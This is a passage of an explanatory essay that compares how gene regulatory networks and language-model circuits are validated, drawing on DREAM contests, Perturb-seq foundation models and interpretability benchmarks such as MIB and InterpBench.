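A gene's variance predicts its response well because some genes react to almost any disturbance. A list that ranks those genes first for every knockdown will score highly, even though it doesn't show which gene regulates which. Attention seemed to beat correlation in RPE1 cells, but it added nothing once the three simple properties were known.

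The models had still learned some biology. In Geneformer's early layers, attention best matched known interactions between proteins. In late layers, it matched known links between transcription factors and their targets, with an AUROC of 0.75 in one layer. Seven of the 18 transcription factors tested had a robust signal when assessed individually. Scoring edges separately within groups of similar cells improved the recovery of known regulation by up to 1.85 times, which is consistent with the simulations, where mixing cell types made inference worse.

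*Systematic Evaluation* also disabled attention heads to test whether the model relied on the ones that best matched known regulation. Disabling the top 50 of its 324 heads barely changed the AUROC, from 0.704 to 0.701, while disabling 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. The paper concludes that the "regulatory" heads are less important than random ones. But 0.704 is the score for attention in layer 13. If the test read attention from that layer, disabling heads in later layers could not have changed the result, because later layers can't affect earlier ones. Heads that match known regulation tend to be in late layers, while most randomly chosen heads come before layer 13. This would explain why disabling random heads lowered the score more, and why disabling every head in layer 14 left it unchanged.

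In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) traced circuits instead of attention. Ablating 120 learned features in Geneformer one at a time revealed 52,116 edges to features in later layers. Many followed a familiar biological order, such as DNA damage followed by a halt in cell division. Geneformer and scGPT also shared 1,142 links between biological processes, 10.6 times as many as expected by chance.

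The circuits were much worse at predicting what happens in cells. Kendiukhov translated the edges into predictions about pairs of genes and compared 282,250 of them with the K562 screen. The predictions had the right direction of change 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the correlation between predicted and measured sizes was 0.038. For 36 of 599 source genes, the predicted targets were significantly more likely than other genes to respond, but about 30 would pass that test by chance. The translation may have caused some of these errors, because it represented each feature by ten genes that tend to be active together.

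A more basic problem is that the models learn to fill in hidden parts of a cell's expression profile from the rest. If gene A activates gene B, each gene's level helps to predict the other's. A circuit that runs from B to A could therefore describe the model accurately but reverse the direction of regulation in the cell.

### Problems that remain without noise

Interpretability researchers avoid most of the measurement problems in Perturb-seq because they can read activations exactly and repeat any run. Hidden common causes are also less of a concern, unless they use learned features that leave out part of the model's activity.

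Other problems would remain even with perfect measurements. In the simulations, mixing cells from two networks lowered every method's score by at least 0.29, although no readings were missing. Researchers make a similar mistake if they average over prompts that a model handles differently, such as the two name orders in the Mary and John task. Scores based on total effects would also still give methods credit for indirect edges, an error that edge patching can expose in a neural network.

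The success of the simple baselines suggests another check for circuits, though this is an inference from the biology. GPT-2 small needs its first MLP layer for almost every task, so finding that layer in a task's circuit reveals little about that task. Researchers could compare the circuit they discovered with one of the same size, built from the components that matter most on unrelated tasks, and see whether theirs does better on the task.

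## How can a recovered network be checked?

Nobody has a complete map of a real gene network or of the circuits in a trained language model, so researchers have to check a recovered network indirectly. They can compare it with edges others have already established, try the same method on a network they built themselves, test its predictions with new experiments, or see whether it does better than a random network.

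### Databases and hand-analysed circuits

The easiest way to check a gene network is to compare it with a curated database. The DREAM5 organisers used RegulonDB as a gold standard for *E. coli*, but *S. aureus* had too few confirmed edges to provide one. Marbach and colleagues compared their *S. aureus* consensus network with RegPrecise, whose edges come largely from computation. Agreement with such a database may only show that two computational methods make similar predictions.

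Most databases describe an edge as activating or inhibiting but don't give its strength, which a network model also needs (Sato, Scutari and colleagues, 2025, *Practical causal evaluation metrics for biological networks*). Many scores ignore even the sign. Suppose gene A represses B, and B activates C, so raising A lowers C. A predicted network with the same arrows, but with A activating B, would wrongly imply that raising A raises C, yet it would still receive a perfect score for its structure. When Sato and colleagues reversed the signs of up to half the edges in simulated networks, two standard scores didn't change. The choice of score also affected which algorithm looked best. On one signalling pathway, a different algorithm ranked first under each of three scores.

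The choice of database matters too. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking*, compared six methods on data from human cells. For each pair of methods, Kendiukhov checked whether the better one became the worse one when a single part of the evaluation changed:

| What changed | Comparisons that reversed | Share |
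|---|---|---|
| Reference network | 34 of 106 | 32.1% |
| Tissue | 26 of 135 | 19.3% |
| Set of candidate edges | 22 of 135 | 16.3% |
| Rules for matching gene names | 0 of 165 | 0% |

If the scores were random, about half the comparisons would reverse, so the rankings contain information. But whether one method beats another often depends on the reference network, perhaps because some databases record published regulatory links and others record proteins that bind each other. The 32.1% figure comes only from immune cells. The six methods also include random baselines, which may account for some of the reversals.

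Kendiukhov also reports that every reversal in the third row came from a change in how well the methods separate real edges from false ones, and none from the higher share of real edges in a shorter list. This follows from the calculation, which treats one method's lead over another as the share of real edges multiplied by a difference in skill. Multiplying by a positive share cannot change which method is ahead.

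Interpretability researchers have no equivalent of RegulonDB, so some have used hand-analysed circuits as gold standards. An automated method is then penalised for finding any real edge that the hand analysis missed. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) argues that these circuits do not fully reproduce the model's behaviour, so they may not be the ones the model uses. Testing against them can also hide differences between methods. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC did about as well on hand-analysed circuits as subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which parts of a network to keep. Gupta and colleagues found ACDC clearly better when they tested both methods on networks with known circuits.

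### Networks built to order

A simulator such as GeneNetWeaver provides a complete gold standard, but Prill and colleagues acknowledge that the DREAM organisers gave up realism to know the true network. In DREAM5, success on the simulated data poorly predicted success on data from real cells.

Biologists have also wired five genes together in living yeast, so that the network is known but the cells and the measurement noise are real. The DREAM2 contest used data from these cells. Mazur, Ritter and colleagues fitted differential equations to the data and report that they recovered the main interactions (*Reconstructing nonlinear dynamic models of gene regulation using stochastic sampling*, 2009). Their method produces many likely networks, which they averaged for scoring. They call this a crude simplification, because the average of two likely networks can be a very unlikely one. Five genes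 have only 20 possible edges between them, so success on this network is weak evidence that a method would work on a genome with thousands of genes.

In interpretability, the closest counterpart to a simulator is a compiler. *Tracr* (2023) describes a tool that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know exactly what each component does. But most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, and its features don't share dimensions the way features in trained models seem to. The paper concludes that researchers will probably never compile a full language model this way.

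Gupta and colleagues instead train transformers to follow a chosen program:

1. Assign each step of the program to a component of a new transformer.
2. Run the program and the transformer on one input, but replace the value of one step, in both, with its value on another input. Penalise the transformer if its output differs from the program's.
3. Do the same replacement in a component that has no assigned step. Penalise the transformer if its output changes.
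4. Also train the transformer to give the right answers without any replacement.

An earlier method lacked the third step, so if the program computed 3x + 2, a transformer could pass the other tests while an unassigned component supplied part of the answer. Gupta and colleagues included the third step and produced 86 small transformers, one of which performs a simplified version of the task with Mary and John.

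Even these circuits are known only for some interventions. An unassigned component that always outputs 5 passes the third step, because replacing 5 with 5 changes nothing, but setting its output to zero could change the answer. Gupta and colleagues found that only the components in the circuit mattered when they replaced activations with averages, but some of the others also mattered when they used zeros.

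On 16 of these transformers, ACDC recovered the known edges significantly better than every other method except EAP with integrated gradients. Plain EAP did poorly. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the models had unusually small gradients, possibly because the models were trained to perfect scores, and this could explain why some gradient methods failed. This possibility also weakens their argument that a method which fails on these simple models will not work on large ones, because a method might fail here due to the training procedure and still work on an ordinary language model.

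In *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran the same methods on ordinary language models and on a transformer they had trained to use a known circuit for the names task. Their results give some evidence of how far a method's success on one model carries over to another. The second column below shows the AUROC for recovering the known edges, where higher is better. The other columns show the circuit-model distance (CMD), the average gap between the circuit and the full model, where 0 is best.

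| | Known circuit (AUROC) | Names, GPT-2 (CMD) | Names, Qwen (CMD) | Multiple choice, Qwen (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
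| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Information flow routes, a method that compares activations without patching, matches the usual EAP-IG on the known circuit but does far worse on the ordinary models. Exact edge patching is almost perfect on GPT-2 but worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did badly there because it tests each edge separately and because they gave it fewer examples, since it is slow. An AUROC as low as 0.28 also suggests a systematic error, since noise alone should give a score near 0.5.

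This comparison includes only one known circuit, so it can't show which methods are best in general. The columns also measure different things. A circuit can reproduce a model's answers with the wrong edges, so a low CMD on GPT-2 does not prove that exact edge patching found the right ones.

### Testing predictions in the laboratory

A new experiment can test edges that are in no database. Marbach and colleagues tested predictions from the DREAM5 consensus network in the laboratory. For each transcription factor, they measured the predicted targets with and without a chemical that activates the factor, such as rhamnose for rhaR or copper sulphate for cueR. They repeated the measurements in cells that lacked the factor. They counted an edge as confirmed if the target responded strongly in normal cells but not in cells without the factor, with a difference of more than 1.8-fold. They confirmed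 23 of the 53 predictions, or 43%.

The cells without the factor show that the chemical doesn't affect the target by some other route, but the factor could still act through another gene, so some of the 23 edges could be indirect. CausalBench's statistical scores don't rule out indirect effects either.

The experiment also shows how much a database can miss. Marbach and colleagues cut off the consensus network at the point where half of its scorable predictions were already in RegulonDB. The other half counted as false. If 43% of those were also real, the true precision would be about 72%. This estimate is rough, because five transcription factors may not represent the whole network.

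The success rate varied between the factors, from 10 of 12 predictions for purR to none for rhaR, which responds to a sugar that was absent from the original experiments. Marbach and colleagues therefore advise against collecting many samples from a narrow set of conditions.

### What the prompts leave out

A set of prompts can have the same gap, because patching cannot detect a head whose output is the same on the clean and counterfactual prompts. Researchers could look for such heads before scoring and label them untested rather than unimportant. They could also report faithfulness separately for each kind of prompt, as Marbach and colleagues did for each transcription factor. For the names task, they would report at least one score for each order of the two names.

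Mueller and colleagues provide eight counterfactuals for every prompt in the names task. One swaps the order of the first two names, and another replaces both names throughout. They note that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If the counterfactual replaces one name with a random one, the experiment measures how the model chooses between the right name and a random name, which is only part of how it produces the right name. A circuit found with one counterfactual may therefore be incomplete for another.

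Testing a circuit on new prompts is easy, but the result depends on how much they differ from the earlier ones. Mueller and colleagues keep a private set of prompts. For the names task, these contain names and objects that appear in none of the public prompts. The usual version of EAP-IG did almost equally well on both sets, with CMD differing by at most 0.01 in each of 11 combinations of model and task. This is good evidence that its circuits do not depend on particular names, but weaker evidence that they would work on new sentence patterns, which can change the circuit a model uses.

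A harder test is to predict the result of a new intervention. The DREAM3 organisers set this test using human liver cells, which they exposed to combinations of a stimulus and a drug that blocks a signalling protein. Prill and colleagues describe 64 combinations, including those with no stimulus or no drug. Teams received measurements from 57 and had to predict the other seven. This kind of test needs no gold standard for the edges, because the organisers can measure the right answers. It appealed to critics of the earlier contests, who had argued that researchers should predict only what they can measure.

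The nearest equivalent in circuit research is to find a circuit with one kind of replacement value and test it with another. In the table above, the circuits that EAP found with average values did much worse on GPT-2 than those found with counterfactual values (0.29 against 0.03). But Mueller and colleagues used counterfactual values in every test, so only the first group was tested with a different kind of value from the one used to find it. This is partly why they expected the second group to do better. A fairer comparison would also test both groups with average values.

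A researcher could follow the DREAM3 test more closely by holding out combinations of components. For example, they could patch many pairs of heads, build an explanation from most of the results, and use it to predict the rest. Neural networks are well suited to this because each new combination requires only one more run per prompt.

### Comparison with random networks

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. In one DREAM3 challenge, teams had to match four measured proteins to seven possible identities. There are 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 840 ways to do this, so a random guess has a 1 in 840 chance of being completely right. To estimate chance performance in the liver-cell challenge, the organisers filled in the missing measurements at random 100,000 times, always drawing from other measurements of the same protein. This is stricter than drawing from the whole dataset,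 which would give teams credit just for knowing that some proteins usually give higher readings than others. Across the four DREAM3 challenges, 40 teams submitted 413 sets of predictions, and most teams did no better than chance.

Random circuits are a much weaker standard, since a circuit can easily beat them without being a good explanation. In the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, they have a CMD of about 0.75. The largest circuits tested there, apart from the full model, contain half the model's edges. If every circuit up to that size recovered nothing, and the score then rose in a straight line to the full model's, the CMD would be 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. So random circuits seem almost useless even with half the model's edges.

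Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose three stricter tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher than the other.
- **Independence:** after the circuit has been removed, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

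Shi and colleagues applied these tests to two circuits that researchers had built into models and four that researchers had found in trained ones. The built circuits behaved as expected. Of the four found circuits, one for repeating earlier text passed two of the three tests, and one for completing descriptions of computer code passed the minimality test. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the four had little effect on how well they matched the model. The team also compared circuits with random ones and concluded that the four were far from random, though they did not meet the ideal.

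A circuit passes these tests unless the data show that it fails, so a poor circuit can easily pass when there are few prompts. If a circuit scores below the full model on 8 of 10 prompts, the difference could be chance, but 80 of 100 would be clear evidence that the two aren't equivalent. The minimality test also becomes more lenient as circuits grow, because Shi and colleagues require stronger evidence against each edge when they test more edges.

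Brain network researchers have more experience with random comparisons, and one of their standard methods keeps each node's number of connections but shuffles which nodes it connects to. For a circuit, this would separate the choice of components from the choice of edges. Suppose a circuit in GPT-2 small has 20 edges from the first MLP layer, which the model needs for almost everything. An ordinary random circuit would contain few edges from that layer and do badly. A shuffled circuit would still have 20, so beating it would be better evidence that the particular edges matter. The random sets in Mahale's experiment had the same total number of edges as the real circuits, which is a weaker form of matching.

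*A Path Already Walked* (2026) argues that interpretability researchers should adopt such random comparisons from network neuroscience, along with that field's knowledge of how its methods fail. It sets out what a transformer's graph must specify for these methods to make sense, and proposes eight uses with criteria for deciding when each has failed. It reports no experiments on transformers. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) has begun to apply the field's measures to attention heads. Before choosing any task, it examines how strongly the heads are connected, whether they are active together and how they form groups. It reports that these measures recover known circuits, but this supports the measures only to the extent that those circuits are correct.

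### Why DREAM was blind

The DREAM organisers modelled their contests on CASP, in which teams predict protein shapes that other scientists have worked out but not yet published. Prill and colleagues obtained unpublished data from laboratories that had no need to enter the contest. In one challenge, they hid the cell type and the proteins' identities. The assessors scored the predictions without knowing which team or method had produced them.

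These rules stop researchers from tuning a method to a known answer, as TIGRESS's developers did after DREAM5, and from choosing, even unintentionally, the test and score that suit their own method.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark follows some of these rules. The organisers test every entry on private prompts, and everyone uses the same models, tasks and counterfactuals. Mueller and colleagues chose two of the four tasks because interpretability researchers had hardly studied them, so existing methods are less likely to have been tuned to them.

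But participants know which models and tasks the organisers will use, and can work on them for as long as they like. Some of the people who helped to choose the tasks and scores also helped to develop the methods being tested. Mueller and colleagues found that the usual version of EAP-IG performed best on average, and two of its three inventors, Michael Hanna and Yonatan Belinkov, also helped to create the benchmark. In the 2025 shared task, Belinkov and another organiser, Dana Arad, helped to write one of the entries. The private prompts limit any advantage this gives, and nothing suggests that it changed the results.

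DREAM's organisers hid the true network, their most important secret, but nobody knows the true network for GPT-2. Organisers could come closer to DREAM's blind test by training new transformers on secret programs and releasing only the weights. Gupta and colleagues have published a method for making such models, but they also published the circuits for all 86 of theirs, so those models can no longer be used for a blind test.

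### Results so far

The 2025 shared task drew far fewer teams than DREAM5, and the results Arad and colleagues report have many gaps. One team's entry covers nine of the 11 combinations of model and task, and the others cover three each. No entry has a score on the model with the known circuit.

As in DREAM5, methods that did well in one setting could do poorly in another. One team's method traces complete paths from input to output instead of scoring edges separately. On the names task, its CMD in GPT-2 was 0.02, slightly better than EAP-IG's, but in Qwen it was 0.57, against 0.02 for EAP-IG. The team with the widest coverage filtered out edges with unstable signs. Its method equalled or nearly equalled EAP-IG in most settings, but on multiple-choice questions in a Llama model its CMD was 0.45, against 0.14 for EAP-IG.

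A second track uses the interchange test to check whether researchers can find specific information in a model's activations, such as which country a city is in. Mueller and colleagues found that features from sparse autoencoders were no better for this than ordinary neurons. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the activations that behave like the chosen variable.

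In the shared task, a nonlinear version of that method raised the average success rate for countries in a Llama model from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that a method this flexible might find information the model does not contain. Sutter and colleagues had shown this risk by matching an algorithm perfectly to models with random weights. Running each new method on a randomly initialised copy of the model would be a useful control, because any success there could not come from anything the model had learned.
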